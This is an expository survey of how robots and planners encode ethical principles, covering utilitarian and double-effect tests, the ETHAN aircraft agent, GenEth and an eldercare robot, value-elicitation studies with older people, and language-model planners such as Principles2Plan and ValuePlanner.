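Pushing the man is permissible under the utilitarian test but not under double effect. In the model, the five people together count for +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the man counts for +1 if he lives and −1 if he dies. The outcome is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pushes him and −5 + 1 = −4 if she does nothing. Pushing passes the utilitarian test because it leads to the best reachable outcome.

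The plan to push the man violates the doctrine of double effect in two ways. The model gives pushing a value of −1, so the plan contains an action that is bad in itself. The man's death is also a means to the goal. To check this, the software deletes "the man is dead on the track" from the effects of pushing and runs the plan again. The man then stays on the bridge, the trolley kills the five, and the plan fails. In the same check on the lever plan, the five survive without the death of the person on the side track, so that death is not a means to the goal.

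| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permitted | forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimov's first law | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden |

Asimov's law also forbids doing nothing, because the bystander could have saved the five. A robot that followed the law strictly would have no permissible plan in either case.

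The check for means depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact for the man being dead and on the track. If a modeller split it into "the man is on the track" and "the man is dead", deleting the death would leave a living man on the track. The trolley would still stop, so the software would classify his death as a side effect. It would then forbid the plan only because the modeller assigned −1 to pushing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and a formal test doesn't remove it.

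The tests that count consequences also look only at the final state, so they ignore any harm that the robot repairs before the end. If a robot frightens a patient who later calms down, the final state contains no fright. To capture this harm, the modeller can add a fact such as "the robot has frightened someone" that stays true once it becomes true. Grandi and colleagues' system doesn't need the extra fact, because the formula $G\,\neg\text{frightened}$ is true only if no one is frightened at any point in the plan.

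Whole plans are harder to test than single actions because several steps can contribute to the same result. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a plan includes both switching on a lamp and lighting a candle so that an object becomes visible. If the software deletes the light from only one of these steps, the object is still visible, so it must delete the light from both to find that light was necessary. In general, it may have to try every combination of steps, and a 20-step plan has more than a million combinations.

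Lindner and colleagues show that the deontological test is quick because it checks each action only once. The tests for do no harm, instrumental harm and double effect are co-NP-complete, meaning that a counterexample is easy to confirm but no known method can always rule one out quickly. The utilitarian and Asimov tests are PSPACE-complete because the software has to compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done. Checking that a plan is permissible may therefore be harder for a utilitarian robot than for one that follows double effect, even though utilitarianism is simpler to state.

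Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, alter the planning model so that the planner can find only permissible plans, whereas a test applied to a finished plan can only reject it. For deontology, they delete every bad action from the model. For a simpler version of the do-no-harm principle, they add a marker for each bad fact. The marker switches on when an action brings the fact about and off when an action removes it. The goal then rules out any plan that ends with a bad fact true and its marker on. A plan could end with a broken vase in the room if the vase was broken at the start, but not if the robot broke it.

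For utilitarianism, Krarup and colleagues' program tries the possible combinations of facts in order, starting with the highest total utility, until it finds one the planner can reach. If that combination includes the original goal, the plan that reaches it is permissible; otherwise, no permissible plan exists. The number of combinations doubles with every fact in the model, so this search would be slow for models much larger than those used for thought experiments. They built these altered models mainly so that a robot could explain why it chose one plan over another.

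### Choosing the least grave violation

An aircraft with failing brakes cannot reject every plan, because rolling straight ahead is also a choice. ETHAN, the system for unmanned aircraft described earlier, handles such emergencies. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built it as a belief-desire-intention agent, a program organised around its information about the world (beliefs), its long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions). It responds to events with plans from a library that its programmers wrote.

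Dennis and colleagues assume that the plans in the library are ethical, because engineers have checked them against the "Rules of the Air" that pilots must follow. The agent starts ranking plans ethically only if no plan in the library applies or the one it tried isn't working. It then asks an external planner for new plans, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate.

Each concern has a numerical rank, and a higher number means a graver violation. The ranks depend on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. To choose between two plans, the agent first compares the worst violation in each. If these have the same rank, it compares how many violations of that rank each plan has, and then moves down to less serious ones.

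In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of the airport staff (rank 3). Continuing straight risks hitting another aircraft with people on board (rank 4). The worst violations for the three options rank 2, 3 and 4 respectively, so the agent turns left.

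In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has nowhere safe to land. The worst violation from landing in a field with people in it is rank 5. For a field with power lines or an empty public road, the worst is rank 4, damage to critical infrastructure. The agent chooses the road because the field with power lines, unlike the road, also carries a risk of hitting objects on the ground, a rank 3 violation.

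Dennis and colleagues used model checking to verify the agent in a third scenario, where an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any time. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as grave. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered 54 states. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later described this result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) as the agent choosing the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

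That qualification matters because the agent relies on the planner to list the right concerns. These scenarios had no general planner, and the researchers wrote the candidate plans and their lists of concerns by hand. The agent also checks only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a crewed aircraft would count as worse than near-certain injury to someone on the runway.

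Nallur objects that the method assumes the designers have foreseen the situation. Dennis and colleagues accept that the situations must be known and must not overlap. If two overlap, the agent may have one ranking that includes damage to property and another that includes harm to animals, but no way to determine which is worse.

### Turning ethical rules into costs

Ranking methods usually need special software, whereas most planners can already search for the plan with the lowest cost. Martin Jedwabny and colleagues have worked on using this ability for ethical planning. *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) discusses a self-driving vehicle that has to get its passengers to a hospital quickly and can take a fast highway or a slow side road. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021), from the same line of work, introduces "ethical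 rules" and shows how to translate them into soft goals in PDDL, which a plan may miss for a penalty.

Jedwabny's 2022 doctoral thesis introduced PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing such rules, and a method for translating them into ordinary PDDL with a cost on each action. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses both. Each rule has one or more good or bad ethical features, such as dishonesty. The user grades each feature from 1 to 5 for importance. A program translates the rules into action costs, and Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, looks for a plan with a low total cost. In *Principles2Plan*, a language model drafts the rules and the user corrects them.

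Zhong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that could take an unauthorised shortcut to a hospital. The shortcut may be justified if the passenger is urgently ill, but it probably isn't on a leisure trip. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose breaking a traffic rule carries a penalty of 2 and delaying urgent treatment carries a penalty of 5. In an emergency, the shortcut has a penalty of 2 and the legal route has a penalty of 5, so the car takes the shortcut. On a leisure trip, nobody needs treatment, so the legal route has no penalty and the car takes it. The same two rules give the right answer in both cases because the rule about delaying treatment applies only in an emergency.

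But suppose the shortcut breaks three traffic rules instead of one. Its cost is now 6, so the car takes the legal route while its passenger's condition worsens. The designer may have graded each rule sensibly without considering what three violations would add up to.

### Setting limits on a policy

The methods described so far mostly assume that actions have predictable results. When results are uncertain, a robot needs to know what to do in each situation that might arise. Planning researchers often model such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

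A designer could include ethics in the reward, but Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons not to. Small changes to a reward can cause large and unexpected changes in behaviour. And a single number for both the task and the ethics implies an exchange rate between them, such as how many minutes of travel time equal one frightened pedestrian. They instead leave the reward to describe only the task, and look for the best policy among those that satisfy a moral principle:

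$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

A policy $\pi$ has expected reward $V^{\pi}$ over time, and $\rho(\pi)$ is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. The "price of morality" is the largest loss in expected reward in any state, compared with the best policy chosen without the principle.

Svegliato and colleagues tried three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory. The first, based on divine command theory, gives certain states zero probability. The second, based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of duties, limits the total expected penalty for neglected duties. The third, based on virtue ethics, allows only actions that a moral role model has taken in the same state.

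They tested the principles on a simulated self-driving car making three trips across a city, where the reward depended on travel time. Forbidding speeds above the limit reduced the task's value by 15% to 20%, depending on the trip. Also forbidding normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic increased the loss to between 21% and 28%. The principle based on duties reduced the value by 16% to 24% with a strict limit on penalties and by 7% to 19% with a looser one. Imitating a cautious driver who also avoids highways, the school and the college caused the largest losses, which were 30% on one trip, 41% on another and 94% on the third, where the car had to make a long detour.

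From these figures, a designer can see how much following a principle worsens performance on a given task, which is hard to find out when the ethics is part of the reward. The figures don't show whether the principle is worth that loss, since a 94% loss may be acceptable for a shopping trip but not for an ambulance.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow moral requirements, once by changing the reward and once by using the principle based on duties. All seven produced a policy that met the requirements and was otherwise as fast as possible when they used the principle, but most did not when they changed the reward. They also finished sooner with the principle, in 24 minutes on average compared with 45. But the sample was small, and the task suited the principle. The experts had to allow a certain kind of fast driving "at most once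 in expectation", which is easy to express as a limit on expected penalties but awkward to express as a reward.

A strict constraint can rule out every policy. The method then returns nothing, and Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the system. This could happen often with a principle that requires zero risk, because almost any movement near people carries some. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) relaxes the requirement for robots that learn by trial and error. It treats a sequence of actions as permissible if the robot remains "sufficiently unlikely" to violate the constraint, so someone has to decide how unlikely is enough.

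### When a minor value conflicts with a grave one

An invented case shows how the methods differ. A hospital robot has to deliver medicine at night and can take one of two routes. One goes through a ward and will wake sleeping patients. The other goes down a narrow corridor where a patient is learning to walk again, and passing close to her could make her fall. The designer considers it a grave matter to endanger the walking patient and a minor one to wake someone. For methods that use costs, the designer assigns a cost of 10 to passing close to her and 1 to each patient woken.

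| Method | Ward route wakes 1 patient | Ward route wakes 12 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | goes through the ward | goes through the ward |
| Added costs | goes through the ward | passes close to the walking patient |
| Hard constraint on the grave value only | goes through the ward | goes through the ward |
| Hard constraints on both values | no plan | no plan |

With a lexicographic order, no number of minor violations can outweigh a grave one. That protects the walking patient, but it can be too rigid. If the chance of a fall were one in a million, most people would accept that risk rather than wake twelve sick people, but a robot following the order would still go through the ward.

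Many lexicographic systems also fail to count repeated minor harms. If the value is "never wake a patient", the robot violates it by waking one. Waking eleven more doesn't change the plan's ranking, so the robot has no reason to pass the remaining beds quietly. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. A designer could write a separate value for each patient and have the software count how many are violated.

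Adding up costs handles numbers and degrees well, but it lets many minor harms together outweigh a grave one. The designer can prevent this by spacing the costs far enough apart, as Winfield and colleagues did with their weights. If the ward has 30 beds, a cost of 31 for passing close to the walking patient would always keep the robot out of the corridor. This works only if the designer knows the largest number of minor violations a plan could contain. Dennis and Fisher object more generally that maximising a single quantity makes a robot's reasons harder to inspect and verify. Comparing totals of 12 and 10 doesn't show which value decided the choice, whereas a lexicographic order always decides it at a single level.

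Hard constraints give the firmest protection when at least one acceptable plan exists, and they let the robot do its task as well as possible within the limits. A lexicographic order that puts the task last, by contrast, would have the robot arrive an hour late to avoid waking one person. But a constraint on the total penalty has the same weakness as adding up penalties to compare plans. If the designer only required the total to stay below 11, the robot could pass close to the walking patient, for a penalty of 10, but could not wake twelve people.

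The methods differ most when every route violates the grave value, as would happen if a patient were also practising in the ward. A lexicographic order or added costs would still produce a plan, while a hard constraint would produce none. Stopping is usually fine for a robot carrying linen, but it could be the worst choice for one carrying urgent medicine. A sensible design might therefore use constraints in normal operation and a ranking in emergencies, which is roughly how ETHAN works.

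All these methods become harder to apply when several people's values count. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that a developer could handle disagreement by requiring a policy to satisfy everyone's principles at once. At the airport elevator, suppose Alice's principle forbids her from going ahead of an elderly person, and Bob's forbids him from going ahead of an injured one. If only one wheelchair fits, no policy can get them both upstairs without violating one of the principles, so both would be left waiting.

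## Where a robot gets the values it reasons with

Every method described so far needs someone to supply the values. Dennis and colleagues decided that hitting a member of the airport staff was worse than breaking the runway lights, and Winfield and colleagues scored a fall as 10 and a collision as 4. Designers usually make such judgments themselves. Some researchers have instead asked ethicists, the public, or the people who would live and work with the robot. Others have each user fill in a questionnaire.

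### Inferring a principle from ethicists' verdicts

In W. D. Ross's theory of duties, which Svegliato and colleagues also used, a duty such as preventing harm is binding unless another duty overrides it. Its defenders give no general rule for which duty takes priority, but they hold that the answer is obvious in particular cases. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) builds on this theory and proposes collecting cases on which ethicists agree, then inferring a rule that would produce the same verdicts.

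Anderson and Anderson wrote a program, GenEth, to do the inferring. In *GenEth* (2014), they explain that ethicists describe each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, using positive whole numbers for satisfaction and negative ones for violation. A case consists of two actions and the ethicists' verdict on which is better.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the example of a patient who refuses to take medicine. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave the matter alone.

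| | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

Preventing harm matters more in this case, so notifying is the right choice. GenEth stores the differences (2, −2) as an example of a better action compared with a worse one, and the reverse (−2, 2) as a worse action compared with a better one.

GenEth starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences the rule requires until the rule accepts none of the wrong answers. If this makes the rule reject a right answer too, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it.

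Two cases about a car that can take control from its driver show the process. In the first, the driver swerves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. The only difference between the options is that leaving the driver alone is 2 points better for autonomy. A single condition fits this verdict, which is that the preferred action must be no more than 1 point worse for autonomy. In the second case, the driver is weaving with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take over, although that is 2 points worse for autonomy. The existing rule excludes this answer, so GenEth adds a clause under which an action is also preferred if it is at least 1 point better for staying in lane.

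If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to account for the difference by adding a duty or using a finer scale. This requirement may be the most useful thing about GenEth, since it makes people state what they would otherwise leave to intuition.

For medication reminders, GenEth arrived at a principle with three clauses. Notifying is preferable if

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge 3 \quad\text{or}\quad (\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge -1,\ \Delta_{\text{benefit}} \ge -3,\ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1)$$

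Each $\Delta$ is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying on one of three duties, which are to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect autonomy. The case of the refused medicine meets the first clause because its $\Delta$ for minimising harm is 2.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable. Neither option involves harm, and notifying scores 2 points higher than accepting the refusal on benefit and 2 points lower on autonomy. No clause applies, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the difference in benefit were 4 points, the second clause would apply and the robot would notify. Under this principle, even a small difference in harm outweighs the patient's autonomy, but a benefit has to be large to do so. Anderson and Anderson had already proved that a weighted sum, like the one on the e-pucks, cannot capture every relation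 of this kind between duties.

GenEth keeps a principle as general as its cases allow so that it also covers new cases, but a principle this general can permit bad choices. The third clause permits notifying even when it is worse in every respect, by 1 for harm, 3 for benefit and 1 for autonomy. The principle also permits the opposite choice, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer the better option. An ethicist could fix this by adding a case, but would first have to notice the problem.

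### The eldercare robot

Anderson and Anderson implemented their method in a prototype Nao robot, which they believe was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes a simulated and a physical version. The robot can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task.

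*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a robot chooses its actions. The robot first reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, such as "battery low" or "refused medication". A decision tree then uses these facts to score every action on each of seven duties. The software derived the tree from examples that the project's ethicist provided. Finally, the robot ranks the actions by a learned principle with ten clauses and performs the highest-ranked one.

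When a reminder falls due, the robot ranks "remind" first. In the duty table for this situation in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), "remind" honours the robot's commitments and every other action violates them. The scores change if the patient has heard the reminder and refused. The table below lists the actions in the robot's order of ranking and omits two duties on which every action scores 0.

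| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient rather than notifying the overseer because the two actions differ only in that notifying intrudes more on the patient's autonomy. It also chooses warning over looking for another task, even though looking for another task would do more good and leave the patient's autonomy intact. Under the relevant clause, the robot chooses the action that prevents more harm if that action is no more than 2 worse at doing good, regardless of any loss of autonomy. If the patient ignores the warning, the robot notifies the overseer.

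The ethicist's verdicts shape the system's principle, and the ethicist's examples shape its scores. The scores strongly affect the robot's choices. If the tree rated notifying as no more intrusive than warning, for example, the robot would have no ethical reason to warn the patient first. The system does not use the patient's own judgment. The robot registers that a patient has refused medicine, but the ten facts do not include the reason, so a patient who dislikes the side effects gets the same scores as one who is confused. The loss of autonomy also counts the same for every patient, regardless of how much they mind a report to the nurse.

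### Comparing the verdicts with ethicists'

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's principles with the "ethical Turing test" mentioned earlier. They gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's. In every dilemma, most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth.

Three things weaken this result. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. GenEth had also learned from 60% of the dilemmas. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the verdicts it learned from, but not that the principle handles new cases well. Finally, each dilemma offers two options, so guessing would match about half the time.

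The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus, and they expect consensus to be common because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Their view may be right about protecting patients from serious harm, but it is less convincing for cases like this one, where the right answer may depend on the patient and ethicists could agree and still be wrong about her.

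### A public survey about an elevator

AJung Moon and colleagues at the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked members of the public instead. In their pilot study, which Moon describes in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), a robot delivering mail needs an elevator that it cannot share. Eight people answered an online survey with twelve versions of the situation. The person in the robot's way was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and was either waiting for the elevator or already inside. The mail was either urgent or not. For each version, respondents ranked four behaviours:

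- letting the person go first and taking the next elevator;
- standing by the elevator and doing nothing;
- telling the person that the mail is urgent and asking them to get out;
- saying that the mail is urgent and asking whether the person is in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, the respondents as a group thought it most appropriate for the robot to start a conversation and least appropriate for it to do nothing. When the mail was not urgent, they wanted the robot to yield and thought refusing to yield was the worst choice. Neither result depended on who the person was or where they were standing.

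Moon's team used the rankings to train a PR2, a large two-armed research robot. A learning algorithm tried behaviours in each scenario. It received the largest reward for the one respondents had ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked least appropriate. Training continued until it reliably chose the top-ranked behaviour. In use, the robot finds the closest of the twelve scenarios to its situation and does what the respondents preferred there.

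The learning added little because the favourite behaviour depended only on the urgency of the mail, so a programmer could have written the whole policy as two rules. Eight people are also far too few to represent the public, and Moon presents the survey as a trial of the method. The respondents preferred dialogue, but their rankings don't settle who takes the elevator in the hardest case, when the robot asks a woman in a wheelchair whether she is in a hurry and she says yes. Moon concludes that the ability to communicate and negotiate may matter more than a set of fixed principles.

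### Interviews with older people and their carers

People who expect to live with a robot have more at stake than survey respondents imagining a mail delivery. The European project ACCOMPANY developed a robot companion for older people who live alone, have no serious mental impairment and are beginning to need help. The project held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, which Draper and Sorell (2016) report on in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers (such as relatives and friends) and 38 paid carers, according to Draper, Sorell and colleagues in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*.

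Sorell and Draper had already drawn up a list of six values from the philosophical literature: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness and enablement, which means helping people gain or regain abilities. They had argued that autonomy should come first when these conflict. To find out whether others agreed, the researchers presented four stories in which the values pull apart:

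- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to walk. She ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online forum.
- Nina, 70, is rude to her carers. Her robot withholds help until she says please.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week. He doesn't want the robot to alert his family, although he once lay on the floor for hours and became ill.

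Participants mostly put autonomy first, as long as the person was of sound mind. They thought Frank could refuse the forum, and many thought Louis could spend his money on online poker. They made an exception for serious danger. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help if Louis fell and could not get up, whatever he had asked for. Many would let him choose whom the robot called and, within limits, how long it waited before calling. One Dutch carer suggested ten minutes, but the groups did not agree on a threshold.

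Before ranking any values, participants usually looked for a way to avoid choosing between them. Older people tended to suggest compromises, such as having Frank try the forum briefly and dropping the idea if he disliked it. Informal carers relied on persuasion. Paid carers talked about negotiating and were less ready to give way. One paid carer would have told Louis that he had to accept the alerts, at a minimum, to keep getting support at home.

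Most of these methods need someone who can listen and give reasons, and participants doubted that a robot could do that. Many assumed a human would have to do the persuading. They also worried that a machine that never tires could wear people down until they complied. Several disliked having a robot refuse to help, since Marie might become dehydrated while it waited for her to fetch her own drink. Reminders to take medicine were uncontroversial. Changing someone's habits or manners was much less welcome, although the Dutch groups were more willing than the others to have the robot encourage Nina to be polite.

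Participants' views on what the robot should do also depended on the role they gave it. Those who saw it as a servant expected it to obey, but one older participant compared a robot that helps Louis gamble to a nurse who suggests a game of poker. A designer who stores "autonomy first" as a fixed ranking would miss that a request can be acceptable to a servant but not to a nurse.

The study gives good evidence of how people reason about such conflicts but weaker evidence of which values matter. The researchers wrote the stories to bring out tensions between their own six values, so participants were likely to discuss those six. Draper and Sorell acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. None of the stories involved a robot with several users in the same home.

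### Differences within one nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned robot that would find a nursing-home resident, remind her of a therapy session, walk with her to the therapy room and hand her over. They held interviews or focus groups with 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders at one home. Participants said in their own words what mattered at each step, then picked the three most important values from a set of 14 cards.

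The study identified 22 values, including eight that were not on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower, but it came up mostly when they discussed a resident refusing therapy, whereas safety was relevant throughout the walk. The number of mentions therefore doesn't measure how much participants cared about a value, and a designer who weighted values by it would get the priorities wrong.

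Everyone agreed that the resident has the final say when she refuses. Caregivers, therapists and relatives wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting a refusal, though the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Staff also wanted the robot to notify them of a refusal so that they could step in.

Residents and caregivers disagreed more sharply about the way back. Residents wanted to decide for themselves whether the robot came with them. One was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. Caregivers replied that some residents cannot judge the danger and might fall or get lost, and one said that in such cases safety comes first.

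Residents and staff also differed over what the robot should pass on. One resident was convinced that anything she told it would stay confidential. Caregivers generally accepted confidentiality but made an exception for a resident's physical and mental condition, and therapists hoped the robot would relay reports between them and the care staff. A robot that met the staff's expectations could easily disclose something a resident had told it in confidence.

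Even the residents wanted different things. One only needed the robot to knock before entering her room, while another insisted that it ask permission. A single ranking of values for all residents cannot satisfy both, which is an argument for asking each person.

The study included only 23 people from a single home, so it cannot show how common any of these views are, but it does show what a ready-made list of values can miss. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) developed one such list, a web tool called the HRI Value Compass, from a review of research on human-robot interaction and two focus groups of technology ethicists. A designer can learn from a list like this that privacy matters, but someone still has to ask the resident about specifics such as the door.

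### Questionnaires and ethical profiles

The ethical profiles that robots use in negotiation consist of dispositions, such as "give precedence to the elderly", each with a grade that may differ by context. Alice might grade this disposition high at an airport, where she usually has time to spare, and low at the hospital where she works. A user can give these grades directly in a questionnaire. She can see what she is agreeing to, but she has to answer a question for every disposition in every context, including some she may never have thought about.

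The Exosoul project, centred on the University of L'Aquila in Italy, has tried a less direct approach. The project, which shares some researchers with the work on negotiating robots described earlier, aims to build a "software exoskeleton" that represents a person's moral preferences when she deals with digital systems. In one study, its researchers gave about 300 young people a questionnaire on their ethical outlook, including how far they believe in universal moral rules, and on personality traits such as honesty and conscientiousness. They grouped people with similar answers into a few broad profiles and examined how well these predicted digital behaviour, such as violating others' privacy or infringing copyright. The researchers plan to start each user with a broad profile and refine it with data about that user.

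Starting from a group profile spares the user a long list of questions, but the robot must then infer what that user would want in a particular situation, and the inference can be wrong. Two people who both believe in strict moral rules may disagree about whether an injured stranger should go ahead of an elderly one. Someone who copies films illegally may be considerate in a queue. A profile that predicts online behaviour would need a separate test before a robot used it to decide who takes an elevator.

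### When people's choices differ from their answers

Even a direct and sincere answer may not match what the person later does. Someone who ticks a box in favour of letting others go first may not do so at the airport if they might miss a flight. People may also give the answer that makes them look considerate. A study that collects both values and behaviour by questionnaire, as Exosoul's did, cannot fully measure the gap between answers and actions, because it compares one set of answers with another.

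Older people in the ACCOMPANY groups found the stories true to life, and one Dutch participant said, "I don't always do what they tell me to do." Others thought that because Marie had agreed to have the robot, she ought to pay it some attention. But one French participant said that if an older person says no, it should be no. A robot that acts on a stored profile has to prioritize either its user's present wishes or her recorded ones whenever they differ.

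The robot could avoid the dispute by learning from behaviour, lowering a value's grade each time the user acts against that value, but behaviour is ambiguous too. Marie wants her leg to heal, but she stays in her chair because walking hurts and she is afraid of falling. If the robot concluded from this that she didn't care about her health, it would stop encouraging her just when she might need encouragement.

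Draper and Sorell suggest a procedure that could also be used for profiles. The user and the provider would agree in advance on what the robot is for and which of its functions the user wants, and the user would keep the right to refuse or withdraw cooperation. The agreement could follow a trial period, so that the user knew what living with the robot was like. If she then departed from the agreement often enough, someone would review the record with her. She might decide to cooperate after all, or they might find from the record that the agreement was wrong. In Marie's case, they might learn that she needs an arm to lean on.

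## Language models that apply ethical principles and values to robot plans

A nursing-home resident can tell a researcher that a robot should respect her privacy, but none of the planners described earlier can use that sentence. Someone has to turn it into a cost, a constraint or a formula, and often has to redo the work for the next job or building. Language models can do some of this work because they can read and write ordinary language.

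Language models are used in robot planning in two ways. In one, the language model writes explicit rules, and a classical planner then finds the plan by searching a PDDL model. People can read and correct the rules before the robot moves. In the other, the language model chooses the robot's next step itself, with any ethical principles included in its instructions. The robot can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, but its choices are harder to predict and check.

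### Drafting rules for a planner

Principles2Plan, Zhong and colleagues' system for turning graded ethical rules into action costs, works in the first way. The user works through four pages. On the first, the user uploads the two PDDL files for the job, describes the starting situation and enters broad principles such as beneficence or privacy. A language model then drafts rules in English for that job.

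On the second page, the user reads the model's reason for each rule, edits or deletes rules, adds missing ones, and grades their ethical features from 1 to 5. The model then translates the rules into code, which the third page shows next to the rules so the user can compare them. The last page shows two plans side by side, one made with the ethical rules and one without.

A care robot might have to bring medicine to a resident who is sitting in the lounge with visitors. The ordinary plan might have it announce the medicine there, while the plan with a privacy rule would have it ask her to come to her room first. If the two plans were identical, the user would know that the rules had changed nothing and could check whether a rule had failed to apply.

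The model translates principles into rules and rules into code, and either step can go wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model that newer ones have since overtaken. The generated rules scored 0.82 on Sentence-BERT similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The model produced code successfully 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but "not exceptional". The similarity score is a weak test of a moral rule, because "tell the nurse" and "do not tell the nurse" can score as close in meaning even though they are opposite instructions.

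Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but they have to be able to read PDDL and its ethical extension. Zhong and colleagues recognise that most of their intended experts, such as specialists in elderly care, probably can't. A nurse could judge whether a rule protects a resident's privacy but be unable to tell whether the code follows it. Zhong and colleagues report no trial with users. Their "user" is the expert who sets up the robot, so the resident has no say unless the expert asks her.

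### Letting the model choose the goals

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, a system for a simulated household agent that must decide what to do without instructions. A language model chooses goals that serve the agent's values, and a classical planner works out the actions to reach them.

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic motives behind human behaviour. Zhang and colleagues adapted them to seven: physical security, a secure and orderly home, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (satisfaction in everyday routines). Each agent has a persona, which is a list of seven weights. The value of everything it does is

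$$\Delta V = \sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\Delta V_{i,t}$$

where $\Delta V_{i,t}$ is how much step $t$ advances value $i$, and $w_i$ is how much the persona cares about that value. For example, suppose that cleaning the kitchen adds 3 points of stewardship and playing a game adds 4 points of pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure gets 2.4 from cleaning and 0.8 from the game, so it cleans. If the weights are swapped, cleaning is worth 0.6 and the game 3.2, so it plays.

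The model first proposes a series of goals, each a lasting change such as "the cup is full". The same model then acts as a critic and looks for a series that would serve the persona better. These two steps repeat for several rounds. The planner then searches for actions that reach each goal. If it proves that no plan exists, the model must revise the goal. After each success, the model reviews the remaining goals, for example to have the agent fetch the milk while it is already at the fridge.

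Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of using a language model in ten simulated scenarios. ValuePlanner's average score for value gained was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from its critic, since it scored 12.4 without it. But ValuePlanner did not express its values any more faithfully than the alternatives. When an evaluator tried to infer each agent's persona from its behaviour, ValuePlanner's match with the true persona was 0.80, while the alternatives ranged from 0.75 to 0.81.

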